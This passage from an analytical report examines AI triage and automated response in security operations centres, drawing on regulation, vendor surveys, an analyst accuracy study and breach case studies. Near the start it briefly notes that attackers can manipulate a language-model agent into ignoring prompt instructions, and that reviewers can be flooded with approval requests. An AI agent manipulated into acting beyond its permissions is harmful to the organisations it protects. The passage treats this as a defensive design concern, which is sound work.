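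The software has to enforce these levels, however a SOC assigns them. UnderDefense recommends putting the limit in the code that carries out actions, because an attacker may make a language model ignore an instruction in its prompt. An agent without permission to disable an account can't disable it, even if an attacker manipulates the model.

UnderDefense also warns that attackers can flood reviewers with approval requests until a tired one accepts a harmful request. Requests should be rare enough that people take each one seriously, which is another reason not to require approval for emails and ordinary sessions.

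### What official guidance and law require

Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the organisation. The US standards agency NIST published its current incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, in April 2025. The guide is voluntary for private companies and follows the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's examples of containment include security tools that act automatically, responders who choose an action themselves and outside providers who act for the organisation. NIST therefore accepts automatic containment but sets no confidence level for it.

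NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the same framework to AI. It too is voluntary, and its three areas are using AI in defence, protecting AI systems and resisting attacks that use AI.

In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate, the US cyber agency CISA and partners in other countries issued guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms that is more cautious about automation. They advise organisations to make sure their SIEM produces accurate alerts before automating responses, and warn that automated responses should not disrupt normal network activity or hinder human responders. A SOC that follows this advice would test its detection rules before debating approval levels, as Kohgadai also recommends.

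Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers will have to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to guard against automation bias. Most alert triage probably falls outside the article. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its recitals state that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool that also monitors how employees behave and evaluates them could fall under the separate heading of employment, so Article 14 is much more likely to cover an insider-threat product that scores staff than an agent that closes malware alerts.

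Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Article 22 is unlikely to apply to closing an alert about a server, and it usually doesn't apply to making an employee sign in again. It could apply to suspending an account that someone needs to earn a living. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

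A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if an analyst has to approve it. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. An analyst who approves every proposed suspension within seconds would probably not meet that standard.

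## What security teams report: surveys and interviews

An approval log shows that an analyst clicked a button, but not whether the analyst considered the evidence. Companies that want to know what SOCs do in practice mostly ask them. Vendors of alert-handling software sponsored nearly every recent survey. Across surveys, the average share of alerts that SOCs say they leave uninvestigated ranges from 28% to 63%.

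### Why the figures range from 28% to 63%

Prophet Security, which sells an AI triage platform, has published two surveys. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) and an article the company contributed to The Hacker News (2025) summarise the first. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises the second. Crogl, another AI vendor, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and CIO Dive reported the results. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* covers a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, and ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers one by Dropzone AI.

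These accounts do not print the questions, so the table gives the words in which they report the answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts a day | Reported wording | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | 960 on average | "ignored or left uninvestigated" | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | Nearly 1,000 on average, median about 100 | "uninvestigated" | 28% on average, median 22% |
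| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 on average | 37% "detected and investigated" | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | "unaddressed" | 63% |
| Dropzone AI | Not reported | Not reported | "never investigated or validated" | 55% |

"Addressed," "investigated" and "validated" describe different things. An analyst who closes an alert after reading only its title has addressed it but has gathered no evidence about it. "Validated" is stricter, since it suggests that someone established whether the alert was real. It is also unclear whether respondents counted an alert as investigated if only an AI had looked at it.

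In the Ponemon survey, "investigated" can mean only a brief look. According to TechSpective, the average organisation surveyed had seven people to manage 4,330 alerts a day. If they investigated 37% of these, each person handled about 229 a day, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour shift. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, and at that pace the same alerts would need about 250 people.

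Averages across organisations also give each organisation equal weight, however many alerts it receives. Suppose nine organisations receive 100 alerts a day each and leave 20% uninvestigated, while a tenth organisation receives 9,100 and leaves 70%. The mean volume is 1,000 and the median is 100, much as in Prophet's 2026 survey. The organisations leave an average of 25% of their alerts uninvestigated, but about 66% of all the alerts go uninvestigated. Kohgadai's 28% is an average across organisations, so it does not support the article's heading that more than one in four alerts go uninvestigated.

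The samples also differ. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025) describes a survey for the security vendor Illumio in which 67% of teams received more than 2,000 alerts a day. In Prophet's 2026 survey, only 27% received at least 500. Either Illumio reached much larger organisations or its respondents counted alerts at an earlier stage, before filters removed most of them.

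Few respondents are likely to have had exact numbers in front of them. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), published annually by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 69% of SOCs still compile their metrics mostly or entirely by hand. Vectra AI's survey results look more like impressions than counts. BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* describes an earlier edition in which analysts received 4,484 alerts a day and could not cope with 67% of them. By the latest edition, the volume had fallen by a third, but the share analysts could not cope with had barely changed. Taken literally, this means that teams went from handling about 1,480 alerts a day to about 1,100. A team that still handled 1,480 would have left only half of the new total unhandled. It seems more likely that respondents in both years felt able to deal with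 about a third of whatever they received.

Prophet's fall from 40% to 28% is too large to plausibly be chance alone, but it does not show that SOCs investigate more. The company surveyed a different group of people, and SOCs can lower the figure by raising fewer alerts. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said they had turned off a detection rule, or might do so, because they lacked the resources to investigate its alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and leaves 400 uninvestigated. If it turns off a rule that produced 170 alerts a day, all of them uninvestigated, its uninvestigated share falls from 40% to 28%, although its analysts still investigate 600 alerts a day.

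A sponsor can choose a survey's question and headline to get a number that suits it without falsifying anything. Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026), the download page for the second survey, describes the research as "vendor-neutral", although the company commissioned it. Still, the surveys agree that most SOCs leave a substantial share of alerts uninvestigated. In Dropzone AI's survey, only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every alert. A SOC can use its logs to count its own share.

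### Ignored alerts that became incidents

In Prophet's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved "material", and 34% said this had happened at least three times in twelve months. Kohgadai defines a material alert as one that risked exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting the business.

Press coverage has made the claim stronger. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes incidents that "exposed data, disrupted operations, or created business risk", which in some cases turns a risk of exposure into actual exposure. Coverage also strengthened a finding from the 2025 survey. The Hacker News article reports that 61% of teams had ignored alerts that later proved to be critical incidents, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs* reports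 that 60% had breaches tied to ignored alerts. Many critical incidents never become breaches, because someone stops the attacker in time.

The 60% is a share of respondents, not of alerts. A SOC with the median figures, 100 alerts a day and 22% uninvestigated, leaves about 8,000 alerts a year unexamined, so one material alert among them would be a rate of one in 8,000. If attack alerts were as common as at the Illinois research centre, about one in 10,000, and occurred independently, a SOC would have at least one among its 8,000 in 55% of years. The survey result is therefore roughly what one would expect if ignored alerts were no more dangerous than the rest, though the Illinois rate depends heavily on a single break-in.

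The same reasoning may explain why large organisations report more of these cases. Among those with more than 5,000 employees, 46% had three or more in a year, compared with 13% of the smallest. Large organisations receive more alerts, so they would have more such cases even if they ignored the same proportion.

The survey also cannot show that investigating the alert would have prevented the incident. Kohgadai gives no matching figure for alerts that analysts investigated and wrongly closed. If 60% of respondents had seen that happen too, recognising attacks would be as much of a problem as finding time to investigate alerts. An investigator who already knows about an intrusion can also pick out an alert that looked like hundreds of others at the time. However, the true share may be higher than 60%, because respondents could report only attacks that somebody discovered.

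The claim establishes that it is common for security teams to have had harmful activity among the alerts they ignored, but it doesn't include a rate that a SOC could use to calculate how many alerts to investigate.

### How much teams let AI decide

When Crowley asked whether AI was a defined part of SOC operations, the largest group of respondents, 40%, said they used AI tools outside the defined workflow. Respondents rated their satisfaction with generative language tools 2 out of 4, near the bottom of all the technologies in the survey. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs now use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The share of all SOCs using AI outside any defined workflow is therefore 43% if the 36% refers to all SOCs, or 51% if it refers only to those that use AI.

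Informal use of AI makes it harder to tell whether a person or a machine decided to close an alert. An analyst can paste an alert into a chatbot, accept its answer and close the alert, and the SOC's records will show that a person examined it. This would satisfy a rule that requires human confirmation. Elastic, which sponsored the 2025 survey, argues that the biggest AI risk in a SOC is an analyst who trusts a tool, rather than a bad tool. Elastic sells tools and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the misses in Bono's trial suggest that the danger is real.

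Prophet's 2026 survey has the most detail on what teams let AI do alone.

| Most that the AI may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Triage with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions | 13% |
| Act with no supervision at all | 0% |

So 43% let AI itself carry out at least some actions. The summary does not define low or medium risk, so two SOCs could put the same action in different risk groups, as the disagreement between Kohgadai and UnderDefense about firewall rules showed.

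Teams are more cautious about closing alerts than the resolve-benign protocol would require. Fifty-seven percent of organisations require a human to review every verdict before closure, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 32% test the AI against labelled data or simulated attacks. Vendor accuracy figures are relied on by 19%, and 5% have no formal process. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Only 40% of the 250 respondents run AI in their SOC. If only they answered, the percentages come from about 100 people, and the true share requiring review of every verdict could easily be anywhere from 47% to 67%.

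Whether a SOC can review every verdict depends on its size. At two minutes per verdict, the median SOC would need a little over three hours a day to review its 100 alerts. The largest companies in Prophet's 2025 survey averaged 3,181 alerts a day, which would take 106 hours, or about 13 eight-hour shifts. A large SOC that claims to review everything therefore either employs many reviewers or spends only a few seconds on each verdict.

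Respondents who use AI also estimated how often its verdicts match what an experienced analyst would conclude. Of these respondents, 30% said at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70–89%, and 22% said 50–69%, while 4% did not measure it. The 50–69% estimates are hard to believe as measurements. If 99% of a SOC's alerts are harmless and its analysts correctly close them, an AI that agreed only 60% of the time would have to escalate about 40% of the harmless ones. Few SOCs would keep such a tool, so many of these estimates are probably guesses or describe only difficult alerts.

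Survey results on trust in AI vary widely with the wording of the question. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% of the 500 security professionals the research firm Omdia surveyed for the security vendor had seen positive outcomes from AI. In the Ponemon survey, 44% called AI in the SOC highly effective at reducing threats, according to Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). In Splunk's 2025 survey, 11% trusted AI completely for mission-critical tasks, according to Security MEA's *Only 11% Trust AI For Mission-Critical Tasks*. The same person could give all three answers, since someone can find that AI saves time without considering it highly effective or trusting it completely.

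Omdia also found that 41% were actively worried about over-reliance on AI. This doesn't show how often over-reliance happens, because people who defer to AI without noticing would not report it, and those who worry may check more carefully.

Confidence in human reviewers is limited too. According to Crogl's release, 52% of Ponemon's respondents rated analysts highly effective as the final line of defence in a SOC that uses AI, which is the role human confirmation gives them. CIO Dive presents this as evidence that people are the most effective last line, but nearly half of respondents did not rate analysts highly effective.

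Security teams are divided over whether AI investigations should need human approval. In Dropzone AI's survey, 23% wanted AI that investigates from start to finish on its own, and 22% wanted the same with human approval. A quarter worried that wrong investigations or actions by AI would harm security. People still do most of the work, and Vectra AI's respondents attributed only 17% of their workload to AI on average. The network security vendor ExtraHop found that 68% of detections still need a person to resolve them (Woollacott, 2026, *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution*). That figure does not distinguish SOCs that require a person from those whose software cannot resolve detections.

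### What interviews add

Interviews reveal distinctions that a percentage omits. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed analysts about security alarms. According to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, that study does not count benign triggers as false positives. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts at the Illinois centre, so two analysts there who defined false positives differently could disagree about whether nearly half of all alerts were false.

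It may also help explain why researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. Moosmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Kokulu and colleagues concluded, contrary to most writing on alert fatigue, that false positives did not significantly affect the SOCs they examined.

Interviews still depend on what analysts believe about their own work. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 55 user studies related to SOCs and found only one that tested whether practitioners could correctly explain their triage decisions. In that study, by Kersten and colleagues (2024), four analysts each judged ten alerts and got 36 of 40 verdicts right, but they chose their reasons from a list. The review excluded studies that were not peer-reviewed, such as *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), a preprint by Singh, Tariq and colleagues on how analysts work with language models.

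### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Moosmann and colleagues then ran their own test at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. Twelve of its full-time analysts judged six cases taken from the SOC's past alerts. They used their normal tools and access rights, but no AI. They had 30 minutes for all six cases and could not talk to one another. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. Hilti, a maker of construction tools, funded part of the research.

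| Cause of the alert | Label | Correct verdicts, out of 12 | Correct verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data packets from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
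| Malicious PowerShell script, quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). An analyst who always answered "false alarm" would have been right 67% of the time. According to the paper's summary, only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, although its case-by-case results add up to 23.

One analyst correctly called the developer traffic a false alarm but gave "download Ubuntu" (a free operating system) as the reason. At this SOC, such downloads deserve further scrutiny because they can conceal malicious activity. The alert was harmless only because a specific rule permitted the developers' tests. By the same reasoning, the analyst would close an alert about a download that nobody had permitted.

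Some explanations only repeated the alert's name or the detection tool's output. One analyst wrote "action was prevented, it is OK", without considering how the attacker got far enough for the tool to intervene. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who explained well. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database of the company's machines. This strengthens the case for an AI assistant that only gathers evidence.

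The explanations may have scored low partly because some analysts knew the reason but expressed it badly, as Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge. Most analysts said they needed more time, and analysts normally consult colleagues when unsure. The three researchers who graded the explanations initially agreed on 82% of their codes, and one considered the only accepted explanation of the developer traffic too vague. The verdicts are therefore stronger evidence than the explanations, but both come from one SOC and six hand-picked cases. None of the twelve analysts had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years.

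### Analysts as the standard for AI

Sophos, Baidu's researchers and many of Prophet's respondents judge their AI by whether it agrees with analysts. The study at the European SOC suggests that this standard is less reliable than it looks. The analysts there gave 69 verdicts, excluding three skipped cases, and nine were wrong. An AI that judged every case correctly would have agreed with them 87% of the time, so it would have failed a test requiring 90% agreement, which an AI that copied their mistakes would have passed.

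The analysts also disagreed with one another. Their individual results imply that two analysts picked at random would have agreed on about 78% of the cases on average. Ordinary alerts are easier, so agreement in daily work is probably higher. But before a SOC sets a target for the AI, it should measure how often its own analysts agree on alerts that are hard enough to need judgement.

The researchers are inconsistent about the correct answer for the Windows connectivity check. They label it a false alarm in their list of cases, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, nine of the twelve analysts missed it, the group's overall accuracy falls from 83% to 75%, and the share of true alarms the group called false rises from 4 of 24 decisions to 13 of 36.

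The analysts recognised 19 of 24 true alarms under the original labels, or 22 of 36 with the connectivity check relabelled. If auditors of closed alerts did no better, 300 checks that found no true alarms would put the upper bound on the share of true alarms among closed alerts at 1.3% or 1.6%, instead of 1%.

Comparing explanations could make the problem worse. If a SOC graded an AI against the analysts' notes on the developer traffic, an AI that identified the firewall rule would agree with one note and contradict or go beyond most of the others. If the SOC trained a model on those notes, the model could learn that software downloads are safe. If the SOC compared only the verdicts, it could not tell an AI that had found the rule from one that closed the alert because it resembled other alerts.

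Testing the AI on simulated attacks avoids these problems. For real alerts, several analysts should judge each one independently, with enough time, and record the fact that decides it, such as the rule that permitted the traffic. The SOC can then check whether the AI found that fact. A majority vote would have matched the original labels in all six cases, but it would not have helped with the connectivity check if the footnote is right. Someone would have had to find out what the machine was supposed to be doing to settle that case.

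## Case reports: alerts that were ignored and automated actions that went wrong

Breach investigations sometimes show what happened to a particular alert, which surveys cannot. Published investigations of large breaches at Capita, Target and Ireland's health service record when a warning appeared, who received it and what they did next. In all three cases, security software detected the attackers before they did most of the damage.

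### Capita: 58 hours to quarantine a laptop

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers pensions and sells security monitoring to other organisations. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined it in October 2025 over a breach two and a half years earlier. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the most precise timeline of the three.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023, 07:52 | An employee's laptop downloads a malicious script |
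| 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| About 08:50 | A further alert tells the SOC that it has missed its response target |
| 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator account, which has wide control over the network |
| 23 March, 13:06 | Security software detects password theft on the laptop |
| 24 March, 18:07 | The SOC quarantines the laptop |
| 29 March, 17:26 | The attacker begins copying data out |
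| 31 March, 00:22 | The attacker begins deploying ransomware |

Capita's SOC aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but it took 58 hours and 7 minutes to quarantine the laptop. The attacker gained an administrator account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert and eventually stole data about 6,656,037 people. Capita agreed to pay a £14 million penalty, down from the £45 million the regulator had first proposed. The penalty covers weak controls on administrator accounts and on movement within the network, as well as the late response.

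Capita often had one analyst per shift, while the ICO considers three typical for a company of its size. Capita argued that the SOC had unusually many alerts, and the daily number of high-priority alerts had doubled compared with the previous six months. But the SOC had met its one-hour target for fewer than 30% of such alerts in every month since November, and it did worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts, than in March. No highest-priority alerts were open that morning, so a more urgent emergency does not explain the delay.

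It is less clear whether anyone recognised the threat. In 2024 Capita told the regulator that it had not connected the script with QakBot, a type of malware that often precedes ransomware. In 2025 it said that its software had stopped the script immediately and that the SOC, which could not disconnect the laptop at once, had raised a ticket to have it removed. If the later account is right, the SOC knew what to do but depended on someone else to do it. The regulator found the accounts contradictory, and noted that the script had in any case run long enough to download QakBot and Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised computers.

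The attack continued after the quarantine because the attacker no longer needed the laptop. On 28 March the user ran a virus scan that found nothing, and Capita reconnected the machine. By then the attacker had held an administrator account for six days. The regulator could not establish whether the SOC had checked the rest of the network when it quarantined the laptop. Almost five days passed between the quarantine and the first theft of data, so Capita had a second, longer chance to stop the attack.

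The ICO concluded that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to a single device. This is plausible, because the attacker still had only an ordinary user's account. But the conclusion is counterfactual, and no tribunal tested it because Capita admitted the infringements and agreed not to appeal.

### Target: an alert that reached the right people

In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and outside experts' analyses. Committee staff wrote it before Target had finished its own forensic examination, so it is weaker evidence than the Capita notice.

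Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November the attackers installed malware there to move the stolen card data out of the company, and a second product, from the security firm FireEye, raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts when the attackers updated the malware on the night of 2 December. Data left the network for two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target's executives testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December, 12 days after FireEye's first alert.

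According to *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014), a security team in Bangalore received that alert on 30 November and notified the team at headquarters in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis team had about two days to act before any data left. In Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, a Target spokeswoman said that the security team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If the spokeswoman is right, Target didn't act sooner because its staff judged that the alert could wait, not because nobody had read it.

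The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", may have made that mistake easier. Senate Commerce Committee staff thought analysts might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised such alarms often. Another retailer, Neiman Marcus, seems to have made a similar mistake many times. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on the DataBreaches site, reports that intruders there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false positives. A classifier like the one at Sophos would have learned from those dismissals to close later alarms too.

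### Ireland's health service: a detection six weeks early

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, attackers encrypted its computers and those of several hospitals with ransomware. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened on 18 March.

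On 31 March, antivirus software on that employee's computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, a program that steals passwords. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the commands but did not block them, and nobody opened an investigation. Investigators later found no significant activity by the attacker between 1 April and 6 May, so the HSE had about five weeks in which cleaning one computer and changing its user's passwords might have stopped the attack.

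The attacker returned on 7 May, took over servers and spread to seven hospitals. On 12 May the HSE's security contractor reported alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan, which staff carried out the same day. The next day the contractor reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, some dating back to 7 May, and the HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. Scanning and restarting are reasonable responses to an ordinary virus, but they do little against a person who is already logged in with administrator privileges.

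The HSE also received an outside warning when a hospital investigating its own alerts asked about two network addresses that belonged to HSE servers. The HSE investigated and concluded that the suspicious activity was coming from the hospital, when it was going from the HSE to the hospital.

At a specialist hospital, staff noticed Cobalt Strike alerts on 10 May and asked their security contractor whether to worry. The contractor replied that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. But according to PwC, the software had failed to quarantine the files. Ransomware hit the hospital four days later. Intezer's memory scans found the same antivirus failure on other companies' computers.

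Two organisations facing the same attacker that week did much better. The hospital that had contacted the HSE, evidently Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, brought in an incident response firm on 12 May, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall. It escaped the encryption, although the attacker had already browsed files there. The Department of Health heard from its monitoring contractor on 13 May, called in outside help and installed new protective software on most of its systems. The software blocked the ransomware across nearly all of its network. Both organisations treated the alerts as signs of an intruder and had someone who could order disruptive measures the same day. However, their alerts came when the attacker was moving quickly and conspicuously, so their success does not prove they would have acted on a single detection like the one of 31 March.

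Nobody at senior level in the HSE was responsible for cybersecurity. Its security operations team had the equivalent of five full-time staff, in an organisation with more than 70,000 devices. According to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, a contractor monitored the antivirus system from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and was on call at other times.

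The HSE spent €51 million because of the attack in 2021. This excludes the voluntary hospitals' costs, and the HSE never counted the staff time spent on keeping paper records and later typing them up. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and restoring the systems took 130 days even though the attackers released a decryption tool within a week. The Comptroller and Auditor General also reports an estimate of almost €657 million over seven years for better security, but this is not a cost of the attack in the same sense, since the HSE's old and poorly separated systems needed work anyway.

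### Unread, misjudged, or beyond the team's power to fix

An alert can fail to stop an attack because nobody opens it, someone misjudges it, or someone judges it correctly but lacks the authority or staff to act.

| Warning | Response | Time until serious harm | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capita, alert on the laptop | None effective for 58 hours | 4 hours, to an administrator account | Probably unread, for lack of staff |
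| Capita, the quarantined laptop | Cleaned and reconnected it | 5 days, to theft of data | Misjudged as one infected machine |
| Target, malware on a server | Passed it on, then decided it could wait | 2 days, to theft of data | Misjudged |
| HSE, attack tools on 31 March | None | 44 days, to ransomware | Probably unread |
| Specialist hospital, 10 May | Accepted that the risk was low | 4 days, to ransomware | Misjudged |
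| HSE, alerts of 12 and 13 May | Scans and restarts | Under 2 days, to ransomware | Misjudged |

More of these six warnings were misjudged than neglected. Six warnings from three breaches are too few to estimate the usual proportions, but they show that having someone look at every alert does not by itself make a SOC safe.

None of the six cases clearly failed for lack of authority alone. If Capita's second account is correct, lack of authority alone explains what happened to its first alert. The HSE's lack of a responsible executive probably made every other mistake there harder to correct.

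AI triage could have helped most with the unread alerts. The Capita alert contained the words "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation" and referred to a written procedure. An AI agent could have worked through the first steps in minutes, long before the attacker obtained the administrator account. But if the agent could only recommend isolating the laptop, its recommendation would have gone to the same overstretched SOC that had already received a notice about the missed target. The agent would have needed permission to isolate an ordinary laptop without an analyst's approval.

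The ICO argues that a properly configured security tool should have raised the alert's priority automatically once it detected QakBot or Cobalt Strike. A fixed rule, without any AI, could also have isolated the laptop on the same evidence. Such a rule would have been tolerable only if it isolated few harmless laptops in an ordinary week.

The benefit is less certain for the misjudged alerts. An agent could have noticed that two separate products had flagged the same server at Target, or that the 16 affected systems at the HSE had begun raising alerts soon after one another. People missed or discounted connections of this kind, and software can easily search for them. But the contractor who advised the specialist hospital relied on the antivirus software's report that it had removed the threat, and an agent that reads the same status field may make the same mistake unless its instructions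 require it to check the computer. An agent would also have needed logs from both the HSE and Beaumont to work out which way the attack was moving between them.

Even when an AI's verdict is correct, someone also has to believe it. The Minneapolis team had already discounted a warning from colleagues in Bangalore, and it might have discounted one from an AI too.

In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in official versions of a desktop program made by 3CX, a business telephone software company. These versions carried the company's valid digital signature. Security products began flagging the program around 22 March, but some customers who saw the alerts took them for false alarms. Security companies publicly identified the attack a week later. The case belongs with the misjudged alerts because customers read the warnings and had sensible reasons to disbelieve them.

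Those reasons would probably have persuaded an AI as well. The program came from a known supplier, had a valid signature and behaved the same way on many computers at once. This usually indicates a software update, and the malicious code did arrive in one. To detect the attack, an AI would have had to give more weight to the program's behavior, such as contacting unfamiliar servers, than to its source.

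### Protective software that did the damage

Target's FireEye software could delete malware automatically, without waiting for a decision in Minneapolis, but the security team had turned that function off. The Senate Commerce Committee staff list this among the missed opportunities, but two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, according to *Target ignored its own warning system*. They said the product was known for mistaking legitimate data for malware, which could interrupt a company's email and web traffic.

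On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to misidentify svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. The software quarantined the file on computers with a common version of Windows XP, which then lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Within hours, the update had disabled computers at businesses, hospitals and universities. McAfee withdrew it the same day, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians often had to repair them in person, one at a time.

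A milder failure occurred on 13 January 2023, when a faulty update to a rule against malicious Office macros caused Microsoft Defender to delete shortcuts from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs themselves stayed installed, but many users could not find them. Microsoft corrected the rule and published a script that recreated shortcuts for common programs, though it could not restore every one. Customers could also prevent further deletions by switching the rule to audit mode, which records activity without blocking it. Monitoring without blocking prevents damage from false detections, but it also lets real attacks continue, as a similar setting did at the HSE on 31 March.

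No AI agent caused either failure, but both matter for anyone who lets one act without approval. A tool's reliability is usually measured as an average, which doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or together. A tool that wrongly isolates one computer a week has the same yearly average, 52 mistakes, as one that works perfectly for ten years and then wrongly isolates 520 computers in one morning. A help desk can easily handle one mistake a week, but losing 520 computers at once could close the business for a day.

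Human triage mistakes tend to be more scattered than automated ones, because analysts differ and work at limited speed. If a person had needed to approve each quarantine of svchost.exe, someone would probably have noticed the pattern after the first few computers broke. But approving every action takes a lot of analysts' time. Releasing each update to a small group of computers first, and stopping automatically when one action becomes unusually frequent, would provide much of the same protection with less work. An AI agent needs the same safeguards whenever its supplier changes the model or its instructions, because a new error could affect every customer at once.

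The McAfee case also shows that an action that seems reversible can be hard to undo. Restoring one quarantined file is easy in principle, but the quarantine had cut off the connection through which the repair would normally arrive. A SOC that plans to isolate computers automatically should therefore test that it can release them, including when hundreds are isolated at once.

Even a correct response can do harm. On 14 May the HSE's managers shut down its entire network, including systems the ransomware had not reached. This removed the attacker's access and was probably the right decision by then, because an organisation that acts late may have only drastic remedies left. But some hospitals whose own systems were largely unharmed had difficulties mainly because they lost access to the national systems that the HSE had switched off.

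### Hindsight, and the cases nobody investigates

Inquiries that work backwards from a breach are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. Forrester's *Target Breach*, a comment by an analyst firm, asks how many other alerts Target's analysts were receiving, and points out that the alerts about the breach could have been lost among them. Public accounts of the breach don't give that number, but how bad the decision was depends largely on it. Letting one alert wait was careless if FireEye raised only two top-grade alerts that month, but most competent analysts might have done the same if it raised two thousand and nearly all were harmless.

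According to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014), Target's finance chief told senators that the company was questioning its judgements "with the benefit of hindsight and new information". That caution is fair, but it also suits a company facing criticism. Security vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to present an alert as obvious, because that makes the product that raised it look good.

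Investigators could reduce the bias by mixing the alert with others from the same week and giving them to analysts who don't know which one mattered. If most of those analysts escalated it, the original decision was poor. If most closed it, retraining analysts would do little, and the organisation should improve the alert or the evidence that comes with it.

A deeper limitation is that cases are written up selectively. Inquiries follow disasters, so the ignored alerts they describe came from attacks. The Department of Health's response is on record only because it happened alongside a disaster, and the McAfee and Defender errors are known because they affected so many people at once. Ignored alerts that proved harmless are certainly far more numerous, but no regulator investigates them. A well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure is possible and show how it happened, but even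 a large collection of such cases can't be used to estimate the chance that an ignored alert conceals an attack, because it leaves out nearly all ignored alerts.

Capita's records come closest to filling this gap. From November 2022 until the attack, its SOC responded late to roughly three-quarters of high-priority alerts, and the ICO ties only one of those late responses to this breach. The published notice redacts the number of alerts. At ten a day, the SOC would have been late more than 1,000 times in that period, and at 100 a day, more than 10,000 times.
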